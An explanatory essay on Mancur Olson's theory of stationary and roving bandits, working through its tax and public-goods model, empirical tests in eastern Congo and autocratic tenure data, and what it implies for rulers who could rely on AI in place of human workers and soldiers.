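# Mancur Olson's stationary and roving bandits, and what they imply about power and AI

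## Why a bandit who stays takes less than one who moves on

Mancur Olson (1932–1998) was an American economist at the University of Maryland, best known for explaining why large groups often fail to act in their common interest. In the 1990s he applied the same reasoning to rulers. A *roving bandit* takes what he can and leaves, so he has no stake in what his victims produce later. A *stationary bandit* holds a territory, monopolizes theft there and steals through regular taxation. Olson argued that a purely selfish bandit who expects to stay will take less than one who moves on, and will spend part of what he takes on things that help his subjects, such as policing and flood defences. Olson used the theory to explain where states come from and why some dictatorships are much worse to live under than others. It also bears on debates about AI, where people ask whether selfish rulers would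 still have reason to restrain themselves if they no longer needed their subjects' work, or if the ruler were a machine.

### The village monarchist and the warlord

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, Olson (1993) traced the idea to two things he had read. One was Edward Banfield's 1958 study of a poor village in southern Italy, in which a monarchist argues that a king owns his country the way a man owns a house, and "when the wiring is wrong, he fixes it". The remark conflicted with Olson's democratic convictions, but he could not deny that an owner has a reason to keep his property productive.

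The other was the story of Feng Yu-hsiang, one of the warlords who controlled much of China in the 1920s. These warlords taxed their subjects heavily and kept much of the money. Feng also used his army to suppress bandits, and Olson credits him with defeating the sizable force of a roving bandit called White Wolf. (The chronology is loose, since White Wolf's rebellion ended in 1914.) Most people in Feng's domain apparently much preferred him to the bandits. Why would they prefer a thief who comes back every year to one who robs them once and leaves?

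Olson starts with the peace and order that people lack when nobody rules. These are a *public good*, which benefits everyone in a territory whether or not they helped provide it. Without them, the victims of theft lose their goods and also their reason to produce anything worth stealing. Everyone would gain from order, and Olson thought that small groups do agree to keep it. A hunter-gatherer band of 50 or 100 people contains only a few families, so each gets a large enough share of the benefit to justify its own effort, and each can make its cooperation depend on that of the others. In a society of a million, a man who stands guard at night bears the whole burden and gets about a millionth of the benefit, so he doesn't do it. Olson wrote that nobody had ever found a large society that established order by agreement among its members.

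This is too strong as a claim about everything large groups do, because people also act from conviction. In a review of Olson's last book, Higgs (2001) pointed to the crowds that came out against the communist governments of Eastern Europe in 1989 without any private reward. But a wave of demonstrations is over in weeks or months, while somebody has to keep the peace every night, and it is harder to find volunteers for that.

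Order usually comes from somebody with an army. Where bandits roam, people produce little, so there is little to steal. A leader strong enough to hold a district does better by settling there, driving off other thieves and taking a regular share of each harvest. Because his victims know they will keep the rest, they plant and save more, and his share of a large harvest exceeds the whole of a tiny one. He forbids murder and maiming because they reduce the output he can tax. He will even pay for a levee if it adds enough to that output. Olson called this "the first blessing of the invisible hand" because the order arises from self-interest rather than goodwill.

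The settled bandit has acquired an *encompassing interest*, which is a stake in the society's total income large enough that he gains from making the society more productive. Olson disliked the phrase "predatory state" for this reason. He argued that a wolf does nothing for the elk it hunts, whereas the stationary bandit is like a rancher who guards and waters his cattle.

Olson meant the comparison to be less flattering than it sounds. The self-interest that makes the ruler provide order also makes him extract as much as he can. The village monarchist was wrong about this. A king is like someone who owns all the wealth in a country, including its people's labour, and can charge a monopoly price for the use of everything. His wants also go beyond what one man can eat or wear. Olson thought that rulers' appetites for armies, prestige and more territory cost societies far more than their palaces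 did.

Olson (2000) makes the same point using ordinary crime in *Power and Prosperity*. A thief in a city of a million makes the city poorer, but he bears only a millionth of that loss, so he takes everything he can. A Mafia family with a secure monopoly on crime in a neighbourhood commits no robberies. It sells protection instead, and keeps the price well below what would ruin its customers, because a shop that closes stops paying. An outbreak of robberies in such a neighbourhood usually means that the family is losing control.

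The book also gave a numerical example of why a ruler would take less. If he cuts his tax from 95% to 90%, his subjects keep twice as much, 10% of their output instead of 5%, and output may rise several times over. Each further cut brings him a smaller gain. Suppose that cutting the tax from 51% to 50% raises output from 98 to 100. His revenue rises only from 49.98 to 50, so he has no reason to go lower. This is the *revenue-maximizing tax rate*, above which output falls so much that he collects less.

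### The model and a worked example

Olson and Martin McGuire, an economist later at the University of California, Irvine, put the argument into mathematics in a 1996 article, *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*. McGuire (2001), in *Failures in Governance*, restates it compactly. The ruler chooses a tax rate t and an amount G to spend on public goods. Y(G) is potential output, which rises with G. Taxes discourage production, so people actually produce only a fraction r(t) of the potential, and that fraction falls as t rises. National income is therefore r(t)·Y(G), and the ruler wants to make this as large as possible:

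t·r(t)·Y(G) − G

Take the tax first. Public goods scale his receipts up or down without changing which rate is best, so he can choose t separately. He raises it until

r(t) + t·r′(t) = 0

The first term is what a slightly higher rate brings in from the output people still produce. The second, which is negative, is what he loses because they produce less. With the rate settled, he spends on public goods until the last unit spent returns exactly one unit in tax:

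t·r(t)·Y′(G) = 1

Dividing by t gives r(t)·Y′(G) = 1/t. The left side is what the last unit of public spending adds to national income, and t is the autocrat's share S of that income. So he stops spending when the last unit adds 1/S. A ruler who takes a third of national income will build only roads that add at least three times their cost to that income, so he won't build one that adds only double.

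The bandit's share of national income, S, also determines how much he takes. Suppose he raises the tax by enough to collect one more unit if output stayed the same. The higher tax reduces output, and he bears the share S of that loss. Once national income falls by 1/S, he loses a full unit and gains nothing from the increase. Under Olson's *reciprocal rule*, a ruling interest therefore stops taking more for itself when the last unit it takes costs society one divided by its share of national income. Olson applied the rule to much more than kings. For example, a lobby whose members earn 1% of a country's income has reason to keep pushing until each extra dollar it wins costs the country a hundred dollars.

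Suppose r = 1 − t, so each percentage point of tax discourages 1% of potential output, and Y = 40√G, so public goods are essential but have diminishing returns. Receipts are proportional to t(1 − t), which is largest at t = 50%, when a quarter of potential output reaches the treasury. The ruler keeps 10√G − G, which is largest when G = 25. Potential output is then 200, and the tax discourages half of it, leaving a national income of 100. He collects 50, spends 25 on public goods and keeps 25. His subjects keep the other 50, and without public goods they would have had nothing. If he raised the tax to 51%, national income would drop to 98, as in Olson's illustration.

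A ruling majority votes itself transfers out of taxes, but unlike the autocrat, its members also earn a fraction F of the country's market income. Their total share is S = F + (1 − F)t, their own earnings plus the tax on everyone else, and they maximize S·r(t)·Y(G) − G. If they are poor and together earn only a fifth of market income, their best tax rate is 37.5%. They spend about 39 on public goods, and national income is about 156.

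| Share of market income the rulers earn | Tax rate | Public-good spending | National income | Transfer to the rulers | After-tax income of everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (autocrat) | 50% | 25 | 100 | 25 | 50 |
| One-fifth | 37.5% | 39 | 156 | 20 | 78 |
| One-third | 25% | 56 | 225 | 0 | 113 |

The majority is as selfish as the autocrat, but it takes less because a tax reduces its members' own earnings as well as the tax base. In this example, both end up with half of national income before paying for public goods, so each stops spending on them when the last unit spent adds two units to national income. The majority still spends more, because its lower tax discourages less of the production that public goods make possible.

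When the ruling group earns a third of market income, it stops taking transfers from everyone else, and the 25% tax pays only for public goods. Raising the tax by one point, with public spending held fixed, would cut national income by 3, from 225 to 222. A group that earns a third of market income would take an extra 1.5 from everyone else and lose 1.5 as its share of the damage. A group that earns half would take about 1.1 and lose about 1.9. Any ruling group above the one-third threshold therefore takes no transfers and chooses the same tax and public goods as a society that had settled all its disputes over distribution. Olson called such a group superencompassing. The one-third threshold is specific to these functions, but the model generally has some threshold of this kind.

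Olson thought that many real majorities might pass it, and he counted this in favour of democracy. Woodruff (2001), in a review of *Power and Prosperity*, objected that nothing in the reasoning requires a majority. Where income is very unequal, a small clique of oligarchs, or in principle one person, could earn more than enough to qualify. Woodruff also asked why Olson assumed that autocrats earn nothing in the market, when the business empires of dictators' families are a cliché. He is right about the algebra, because F measures income and not the number of people, and McGuire himself wrote of ruling elites with broad ownership stakes. So the model favours rulers who earn much of their living in the economy they tax, whatever their number.

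The theory's prediction about public goods is also less reliable than its prediction about taxes. The 1996 article held the amount of labour fixed. McGuire (2015), in *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance*, let people choose how much to work and found that the result can reverse. Heavy taxation may shrink the tax base so much that an autocrat invests more in public capital than a government that taxed less would, in order to recover some of the loss.

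### How long the ruler expects to stay

This algebra does not include time, even though the theory is about staying and leaving. Skaperdas (2011) notes in *Proprietary Public Finance* that the 1996 model is static and contains no formal argument that a stationary bandit is better than a roving one. Comparing the two requires a model that includes the ruler's future.

Suppose settled taxation yields him 25 a year, as in the example. Alternatively he can seize the whole national income of 100 this year, after which his frightened and impoverished subjects yield only 5 a year. Let δ be his *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of next year's income relative to this year's. Restraint is worth 25/(1 − δ) to him, and seizure is worth 100 + 5δ/(1 − δ). Restraint pays if

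25 ≥ 100(1 − δ) + 5δ

which means that δ must be at least 75/95, or about 0.79.

Most people are more patient than that, but a ruler also has to consider that he may be overthrown. If he values next year's income at 0.95 of this year's and faces a risk p of overthrow each year, his effective discount factor is 0.95(1 − p), which drops below 0.79 once p exceeds about 17%. At a risk of 20%, restraint is worth 104 to him and seizure 116, so he behaves like a roving bandit even though his character and his army haven't changed.

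Risks of this size are realistic. *Property and Contract Rights in Autocracies and Democracies* (Clague, Keefer and colleagues, 1996), which Olson co-wrote, used data for 1948–82 to calculate how often autocrats faced coup attempts. The probability was 32% in the first year of rule and 20% in the second, and it stayed below 10% in most years after the sixth. These figures include failed coups, so the chance of losing power was lower, and the 17% line comes from invented numbers. Still, if Olson is right, a dictator's first years should be the most dangerous for anyone with property.

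The threshold also depends on how much damage plunder does. If the subjects could still yield 15 a year after being robbed, restraint would require a discount factor of about 0.88, and a yearly risk of just 7% would be enough to make the same ruler plunder. When plunder does less harm to his future income, he has to be more patient and secure before he leaves people alone. Even a long *time horizon*, meaning how far ahead he counts income as his own, may not be enough by itself to restrain him, and Stalin and Mao are the obvious hard cases.

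Olson argued that a ruler gains by confiscating any asset that will yield less in taxes over the rest of his tenure than it is worth. A ruler who thinks only about the coming year will therefore take nearly any convenient estate or factory. He will also repudiate his debts, stop enforcing long-term contracts and print money to spend, since somebody else will have to deal with the inflation. War can have the same effect on a ruler whose throne is safe. If he does not know which provinces he will hold next year, he has little reason to spare any particular one, and Olson noted that complete uncertainty about borders amounts to roving banditry.

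### Promises and heirs

Prosperity depends both on the ruler's patience and on what his subjects expect of him, because they decide whether to invest. A far-sighted autocrat would like to promise that he will never confiscate anything, but no court can hold him to it. If judges could overrule him, he would not be an autocrat. His subjects also know that a king who is secure today may be desperate next year. So they invest less than they would if they could rely on his promise, which reduces his tax receipts even if he never seizes anything.

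Skaperdas extends the worry to everyday taxation. People won't believe a ruler who announces a tax rate much lower than what he could take by force, so they put effort into guarding their output from him as well as from bandits. In one of Skaperdas's examples, where the ruler is better at extraction than ordinary bandits, a producer ends up with 4/27 of what he could have made undisturbed, compared with a quarter under anarchy. That contradicts Olson, who held that the subjects of a stationary bandit are better off than they would be with no ruler. Whether they are better off depends on how much of his strength the ruler can use against them.

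A ruler's supporters have a similar problem. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, models a leader's temptation, once in power, to withhold the rewards he owes the supporters who put him there. Supporters who foresee this have less reason to fight for him, so a ruler can do better for himself by accepting constitutional checks on his power.

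An absolute ruler cannot tolerate an independent body with the power to install his successor, because it could use the same power to remove him. Autocracies are therefore prone to succession crises, and everyone plans less far ahead as one approaches. Olson remarked that subjects have good reason to mean it when they shout "long live the king". He also used the risk of succession crises to explain why people put up with hereditary monarchy, although the king's eldest son is almost never the most able person for the job. An agreed heir makes a fight over the throne less likely, and a king who cares about his dynasty is more patient because he also counts income that will arrive after his death.

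Olson's reply to the village monarchist was that property in a secure democracy does not depend on how far ahead the leader looks. He conceded that elected leaders often have shorter horizons than dictators, and that democracies lose a good deal of efficiency as a result. But the courts that can make a defeated president leave office can also make the government honour a contract, and people in secure democracies set up trusts for their great-grandchildren. Woodruff thought Olson made this sound too automatic, since rules can protect the powerful and leave others with nothing. The United States Constitution set up courts and elections but did nothing for the property rights of slaves or married women.

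## Where the model holds up and where it fails

Olson argued mainly from logic and cases such as Feng Yu-hsiang, but economists and political scientists have since tested several of his claims against data. The evidence is good on why bandits settle and on what they do once they can no longer stay. It is much weaker on whether a secure ruler is good for the people under him.

### Taxing coltan and gold in eastern Congo

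Since the 1990s, armed groups in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo have both robbed villages and governed them, so the region offers an unusual chance to watch Olson's bandits at work. Sánchez de la Sierra (2018), in *On the Origins of the State*, reconstructed the history of 239 villages and 411 mining sites year by year from 1995, using residents' memories. (The *Journal of Political Economy* published the study in 2020.)

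The study relies on two jumps in mineral prices that had nothing to do with Congolese armed groups. In 2000, Sony's new PlayStation 2 set off a rush for coltan, an ore used in electronics, and its price rose from $90 to $590 a kilogram before collapsing at the end of the year. The price of gold climbed after 2006, when investors around the world wanted a safe asset, and by 2012 gold cost up to six times as much.

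A coltan miner digs about 20 kilograms a day, and porters carry the ore away in bags of up to 75 kilograms, so anyone with a gun and a roadblock can tax it. A gold miner finds between a tenth of a gram and ten grams a day, and can swallow the gold to hide it from anyone taxing it.

When coltan became more valuable, armed groups took control of coltan mines, taxed the ore as it left and protected the miners. When gold became more valuable, they settled in the villages where families spent the miners' earnings. They taxed the food markets there, appointed officials to collect the taxes and sold permits to work in the mines. The estimates imply that a sixfold price rise makes a stationary bandit about 13 percentage points more likely at a coltan mine and about 22 points more likely in a gold-mining village. The gold price had no clear effect on whether one settled at the gold mines. So a bandit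 settles only where people are productive and he can find what they produce.

These results do not show that staying makes a bandit gentler. A rich mine gives him more to gain by staying, but it also attracts rivals, so he is more likely to lose it. In 2000, the share of coltan-mining communities that suffered an attack rose by 65 percentage points, compared with 25 points in gold-mining communities.

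### From tax collectors to raiders

*Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* (Henn, Mugaruka, Sánchez de la Sierra and colleagues, 2024) separates the two effects by looking at bandits who suddenly lost their territory. The FDLR, a Rwandan rebel group, had governed much of Basile, a Congolese district, since 2005. It collected about $65 a year from each household and ran courts, and the villages it ruled suffered attacks about half as often as others. In 2009 the Congolese army and United Nations troops drove it out, but the army had too few men to guard the villages, and the rebels moved into the forest nearby.

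The men who had taxed these villages then began to rob them. The yearly chance of an FDLR attack on a village rose by 24 percentage points, from 7%. The raids continued for four or five years, until the army secured the district and the rebels moved away.

Villagers attributed about 90% of the increase in attacks to pillage, and the raiders targeted richer households rather than officials or the chief's relatives, which suggests that revenge was not the main motive. A shortage of money alone doesn't explain the attacks either. It should have led the rebels to rob every village within reach, but attacks did not increase where they still collected regularly.

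Henn and colleagues also worked out how patient such a group has to be for taxing to pay better than raiding. An average raid took goods worth about $5,465, while taxing a village brought in about $17,900 a year. A raid was worth less than four months of taxes, so a group that expected to collect for longer than that earned more by not raiding. The threshold was low partly because the villagers owned little that raiders could carry off. In a country where houses, factories and savings are worth several years of income, a ruler would need to be more patient.

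Although the study covers one rebel group in one district, it is the best evidence for Olson's mechanism because the same fighters treated the same villages differently once they could no longer expect to return and collect from them.

### Years in office

Researchers can't run a comparable test on national rulers or observe how long a dictator expects to last. Clague and colleagues used the years he had already served as a stand-in, because coups become rarer the longer a ruler survives. They compared those years in power with six measures of property and contract rights between 1969 and 1990, including inflation, credit ratings and the share of a country's money that people kept in banks rather than cash.

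Longer-serving autocrats scored better than newer ones on all six measures, though only three of the differences were statistically significant. Within countries, five of the six improved significantly as an autocrat's tenure lengthened, but only one did for elected leaders. This fits Olson's model well, because how long a leader expects to rule should matter less where courts protect property. The link between tenure and the measures was also much weaker for autocrats who faced a partly effective legislature.

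The direction of causation is less certain, since an autocrat may last because he protects property and the economy does well. To address this, Clague and colleagues predicted each autocrat's tenure from his age when he took power and his predecessor's tenure, but these were poor predictors. Only two of the six results were statistically significant, and one of those was in the wrong direction.

Papaioannou and van Zanden (2012), in *The Dictator Effect*, found nearly the opposite. They compared economic growth with rulers' years in office in 58 countries in Africa and the Near East from 1960 to 2009. Each additional year in office was associated with a drop of 0.13 percentage points in the annual growth of income per head. After twenty years that adds up to 2.6 points, which is more than the sample's average growth of about 1.6% a year.

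This is also a correlation. The method allowed for fixed differences between countries, but not for the effect of growth on how long rulers stay in office. Bad economic times make coups more likely, which should make long-serving rulers look better than they are, so this bias can't explain the result. A different bias might explain it, because rulers often take power after a crisis and the recovery makes their first years look better.

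Both findings could be true. Clague and colleagues used the logarithm of tenure, which gives most weight to the early years, when a new ruler is securing his position, while the growth study picks up decay over decades. Its 2012 version suggested that an ageing dictator's time horizon shrinks until he becomes a roving bandit. I doubt age alone has this effect, since even an 80-year-old American man can expect to live more than five years.

 

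The journal version, *The dictator effect* (Papaioannou and van Zanden, 2014), puts more weight on bad information and on how power changes a person's character. People are afraid to bring a dictator bad news, so he understands his country less and less. If this is right, a ruler can intend to look after his tax base and still ruin it.

With each year a ruler stayed in office, growth fell about half as fast in monarchies as in single-party states, though the difference is uncertain. This fits Olson's theory only partly. He expected kings with heirs to be patient, but a ruling party can also outlive its leader, so it should be patient for the same reason.

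### Stalin and Mao

The economist Tyler Cowen has cited Stalin and Mao as objections to the theory. Each ruled for about 25 years, and each was responsible for the deaths of millions of the people whose work he taxed. The statistics on tenure don't help assess this objection, because Clague and colleagues' sample leaves out most communist countries.

Olson answered by pointing to rulers' desire for armies and prestige. Stalin wanted tanks and steel mills more than comfortable subjects, so Soviet poverty does not show that he failed to maximize revenue. In *Power and Prosperity*, Olson argued that Stalin had found a way to collect a larger share of output than earlier autocrats. The state took over nearly all land and capital and kept the income from them. It set basic wages very low, which worked like a heavy tax on the first part of everyone's labour, but paid bonuses and piece rates for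 additional output.

Suppose a worker produces 100 roubles' worth of goods. A flat tax of 68% would take 68 roubles and leave him 32 kopecks of each additional rouble. The state could instead take all of the first 60 roubles and 20% of the rest. It would still collect 68 roubles, but he would now keep 80 kopecks of each additional rouble, which gives him a good reason to work harder, and he would be poor enough to need the money.

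This account explains a lot, but it removes one of the model's more comforting parts. Rulers have much less reason to be moderate if they can take most of what people produce while still rewarding them for producing more.

Olson's model does not explain the mass deaths under Stalin and Mao. In 1937 and 1938 Stalin's police shot nearly 700,000 people, including much of the Red Army's senior command, which weakened the army only a few years before Germany invaded. Mao's Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialize China rapidly, helped to cut the grain harvest by more than a quarter between 1958 and 1960. By most estimates, tens of millions of people died in the famine, which also destroyed much of what Mao could tax.

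Olson's theory makes a testable prediction only if revenue means resources that the ruler can actually use. If it also included the prestige, safety, or satisfaction of their beliefs that Stalin and Mao might have sought, nothing a ruler did could count against the theory. Under the narrower definition, Stalin's wage system fits, but his purge and Mao's Great Leap do not. Bad information accounts for part of the Chinese disaster, since local officials reported harvests that did not exist and the state took its share based on the reported figures.

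### Is a settled ruler better than none?

Like Skaperdas, Boaz Moselle and Benjamin Polak doubted that a stationary bandit's subjects are always better off than people with no ruler. Their *A Model of a Predatory State* (2001) compares anarchy, organized banditry and a state run for the ruler's benefit, and shows that such a state can leave ordinary people worse off than anarchy.

A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose that under anarchy people produce a third of what they could, and thieves take half of what they produce, leaving them about 17% of potential output. A ruler then drives out the thieves. His subjects have few alternatives to working, so taxes discourage them only a little, and at a tax rate t they produce (1 − t)^¼ of their potential. His revenue-maximizing tax rate is 80%. Output doubles to 67% of potential, so someone who looked only at output would think the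 ruler had done a great deal of good. But people keep only a fifth of that output, or about 13% of potential, which is less than they kept under anarchy.

The evidence from Congo is mixed. Sánchez de la Sierra measured welfare using households' livestock purchases, how many weddings took place and how many people moved into a village. By this measure, welfare was 0.24 standard deviations higher when a militia settled in a village and 0.32 higher when a unit of the Congolese army did. Armed groups from outside the region brought no clear improvement. He found a similar pattern when he used a 2003 peace agreement, under which many groups withdrew, to isolate the effect of their presence.

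Olson's theory relies only on self-interest, so it doesn't obviously explain this difference. Outside groups guarded the mines about as often as militias did. Sánchez de la Sierra attributes the difference to militias and the army caring more about the population. But the benefit came mainly from regional militias, which villagers regarded as legitimate in only 20% of cases, compared with 17% for the outsiders. So it isn't clear what made the militias better to live under.

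Losing a settled bandit can still be worse than having one. Henn and colleagues found that after the army drove the FDLR out of Basile, the average household's yearly payments to armed men fell from $67 to about $43, even counting stolen goods. But the share of villages that suffered a kidnapping in a given year rose from 6% to about 30%. Few families would have chosen that exchange. Their alternative to the settled bandit, though, was an army that collected informal taxes and raiders who came at night, which is a lower standard of comparison than the one Moselle and Polak had in mind.

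### When growth threatens the ruler

Stalin's purge makes more sense if a ruler cares above all about staying in power. Olson's ruler welcomes growth because he gets a share of it, but growth can also enrich or bring together people who might overthrow him. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson model this fear in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006). Rulers in their model block new technologies and institutions when adopting them would make the rulers easier to replace. Their examples include Russia under Nicholas I and Austria under Francis I, whose governments held back railways and factories for fear of the social changes these would bring.

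A long time horizon can make things worse when development threatens a ruler's hold on power. For example, a ruler might collect 25 a year, value next year's income at 0.95 of this year's, and face a 2% yearly risk of overthrow. His position is then worth about 362 to him. A railway would raise his income to 30, but it would also help his opponents organize, which would raise the risk to 5%. That would reduce the value of his position to about 308, so he blocks the railway. A ruler who values next year's income at half of this year's would gain from the same railway, because the value of his position would rise from about 49 to 57. The added risk matters more to the patient ruler because he places more value on the future income he could lose.

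Acemoglu and Robinson argue that a ruler is most likely to block progress when he is comfortable but an innovation could end his advantage. If nothing could dislodge him, he has no reason to fear a railway. If he has strong competitors, he may have to accept change because he will lose power if he falls behind. A foreign threat can also change a ruler's mind, as Russia's defeat in the Crimean War did for Nicholas's successor.

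The argument is consistent with Olson's point about theft. A king who forbids railways may still keep his taxes moderate and his courts honest. But an encompassing interest gives him a reason to want growth only as long as he expects to collect the proceeds himself.

Some autocracies grow very fast, and people sometimes credit this to far-sighted leaders. *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term* (2025) tested that idea by comparing "long-term benevolence" in democracies and autocracies. Democracies were at least as likely as autocracies to reach any given level of it. Growth rates vary more among autocracies, but the study did not find this extra variation in wider development outcomes. It concludes that fast autocratic growth probably comes from the regime's self-interest. Olson would have agreed about the motive, though he expected self-interest to lead autocrats to provide more public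 goods than these results suggest.

A ruler also has to share what he takes, because nobody rules alone. *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, sets out this idea as selectorate theory. The selectorate is everyone who could take part in choosing a leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support he needs. Suppose he has $100 million to spend on keeping that support. If he needs 1,000 generals, officials and businessmen, he can give each $100,000. If he needs ten million voters, he can give each only $10, so he will do better to spend the money on roads and schools that benefit them all.

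A ruler can pay his supporters least when the coalition is small and the selectorate is large, because each of them knows that a new leader could easily find somebody else. Such a ruler can survive for decades while governing badly. Years in office are therefore an unreliable sign of good incentives, since a long tenure may mean only that he pays the right people. Clague and colleagues accepted part of this, noting that an autocrat's survival usually depends on his soldiers, police and allies, and that an insecure autocrat may confiscate property to pay them.

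Olson's arithmetic can still hold when a ruler has to pay supporters. If he pays them a fixed sum from the treasury, his best tax rate is still the one that brings in the most money. Paying them with monopolies, import licences or permission to steal does damage, since these shrink the economy he taxes. Paying them also does damage when he has to do it now and cannot use next year's revenue.

Rewarding people who could threaten the ruler may also encourage others to become a threat. Congo's 2003 peace agreement gave rebels posts in the national army, and Henn and colleagues found that violence did not increase in the villages it affected. But many new armed groups appeared in the following years. The timing suggests but doesn't prove that the agreement encouraged them, though many openly demanded senior army posts of their own.

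## Rulers who no longer depend on their people

Every ruler discussed so far has needed other people to produce the income he taxes and to carry the weapons that keep him in power. AI could take over much of both jobs. Since 2025, several writers have argued that a selfish ruler might then have no reason to leave people alone or to build anything for them. Most of them reached that conclusion without using Olson's model, which supports only part of their reasoning.

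### The lesson of the oil states

*The Intelligence Curse* (Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, 2025) bases its argument on rentier states, whose governments get most of their revenue from a resource such as oil instead of from taxes on their citizens' work. These countries tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse.

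Drago and Laine attribute the resource curse to incentives. Governments pay for schools, roads and reliable courts because productive citizens bring in more tax, and because citizens can vote a government out or rebel. A government with oil needs only enough workers and roads to get the oil to a port. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies to treat people the same way once their income comes from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any work a person can. They call this the intelligence curse and think it would be worse than the resource curse, because oil runs out and still takes some people to manage. The rulers they describe, much like Olson's, invest in people only for the return, but they draw on research about oil states rather than on Olson.

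Rulers with similar oil wealth can treat their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, each had one autocrat for decades, and resource income in both was a little over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010, and the president's circle kept the oil money.

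Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to fear of revolt. Sultan Qaboos of Oman came to power in 1970 during a rebellion and spent on welfare to win people over. Drago and Laine doubt that fear of revolt would protect anyone from a ruler with advanced AI. He could go back to repression once the danger had passed, and with automated surveillance and cheap armed drones he might never face a credible threat.

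Norway is the more hopeful case. Its government gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and has saved so much of it that the national fund holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per citizen. Norway had been a stable democracy with honest officials for decades before it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway's experience is good evidence that a democracy can cope with a windfall. It is much weaker evidence about what happens when citizens' work loses its value, because Norwegians kept working, paying taxes and serving in the army.

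### What automated income changes

In Olson's model these are separate problems. The autocrat in the earlier example taxes at 50%, spends 25 on public goods and keeps 25. The following extension is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published result. Suppose machines bring him another 200 a year, whatever his subjects do. He now wants to maximize

200 + t·(1 − t)·40√G − G

Olson's ruler gets the 200 whichever tax rate and budget he picks, so his best choices are the same as before. He would take money from both the ground and his people, whereas Drago and Laine ask why a government would take money from its people when it can get it from the ground.

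The ruler changes his behaviour when his subjects can produce less. Suppose their productivity falls to a fraction a of its old level, perhaps because machines do most jobs better. Their potential output is then 40a√G, and his net take from them is 10a√G − G. This is largest when G = 25a², where it also equals 25a².

| People's productivity compared with before | Public-good spending | People's after-tax income | Ruler's net take from them |
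|---|---|---|---|
| Double | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Unchanged | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Half | 6.25 | 12.5 | 6.25 |
| One-tenth | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

When productivity falls to a tenth, people's after-tax income falls to a hundredth. They would have kept 5 if the ruler had gone on spending 25 on public goods, but he cuts that spending because it no longer brings him much tax.

If AI instead makes people more productive, the ruler spends more on them. A fall in labour's share of national income therefore does not by itself remove his interest in his subjects. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, note that total earnings could rise even as that share collapses, because total output might be so much larger. In the model, the ruler neglects his subjects only if what they can earn falls in absolute terms.

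People might also benefit from things the ruler builds for his machines. Suppose the public goods his subjects use also raise his income from the machines, by as much as they once raised his income from his subjects. He would then spend about 30 on public goods even if his subjects were a tenth as productive as before, and they would keep 5.5 instead of 0.5. This would work for peace, roads and a power grid, but not for primary schools or maternity wards, which machines don't need.

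Many oil states neglect people who could still be productive. One possible reason is that extra income gives a ruler more to lose. Suppose the patient ruler who blocked a railway in the earlier example could build schools instead. Like the railway, they would raise his yearly take from 25 to 30, but they would raise his risk of overthrow only from 2% to 3%. He would build them, because the value of his position would rise from about 362 to 382. If he also had 200 a year from oil or machines, he would not build them, because the value of his position would fall from about 3,261 to 2,930. Eibl and Hertog similarly argue that oil-rich rulers get little economic return from welfare and dislike its political effects.

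### When the land is worth more than the people

The worst outcome so far is neglect, but a ruler may also gain by displacing people, because they occupy land and use water and electricity. When they were fully productive, displacing them paid only if he had another use for those resources that brought in more than 25 a year. At a tenth of their old productivity, any use that brings in more than 0.25 a year is enough, leaving aside the cost of moving them.

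In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe how this could happen without any ruler ordering it. If AI businesses can pay more for land and energy than people can, markets will move those resources to the businesses, and people may be unable to afford necessities even in a booming economy. They argue more broadly that governments and economies serve people partly because they depend on people to function, and that each step of automation reduces this dependence. They cite the historian Charles Tilly on states' need for taxpayers and soldiers, but do not cite Olson.

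*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption matters because people's productivity has to fall a long way before they are worth displacing. When people are half as productive as they were, the ruler in the example still collects a quarter of what he used to.

A rich ruler could also be generous. If machines earned him 200 a year, keeping public goods at 25 for people with a tenth of their old productivity would cost him about 20. If they earned him 20,000, it would cost a thousandth of his income, so even mild goodwill might be enough. Drago and Laine accept that abundance would soften the harm, but reply that neither greed nor competition between states has a natural limit. Olson thought rulers' appetites for armies and prestige had no natural limit either. Olson's bandit mattered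 because people could prosper under him without his goodwill, whereas people under this ruler would depend on it.

### Officials and soldiers

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, considers how the rich would behave if they no longer needed anybody's labour. A feudal lord specialized in violence and could not grow his own food, so he protected the peasants who did. Industrial elites needed healthy, educated workers and feared strikes and riots, so they accepted public schools and wider voting rights. Carvalho worries that AI and robots could end this mutual dependence. A family with a car factory might convert it to make robots that grow the family's food and clean its house. The family would then have no material reason to support a universal basic income, and the state would have no wages or sales to tax. Carvalho presents this as a catastrophic but unlikely outcome.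 He cites Skaperdas on conflict, but not Olson.

Being ignored by the rich would not necessarily ruin everyone else. People the rich no longer employ could still farm, build houses and look after each other's children, as long as they had land and somebody kept order. Carvalho's scenario is most dangerous when combined with competition for resources.

The economist Roger Myerson's *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes "networkers", who could do their jobs from home during the covid-19 pandemic, from "caretakers", who had to work in person. Motors and electricity replaced muscles and created more work for people who process information. Myerson suggests that the large, literate middle class this produced may have helped democracy spread. AI, by contrast, can replace networkers. Because it makes administration cheaper, he expects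 it could lead to larger organizations directed by fewer people.

A ruler in Myerson's scenario would still need farmers, nurses and electricians, but he would have less need for the civil servants who can delay an order, leak it or refuse to carry it out.

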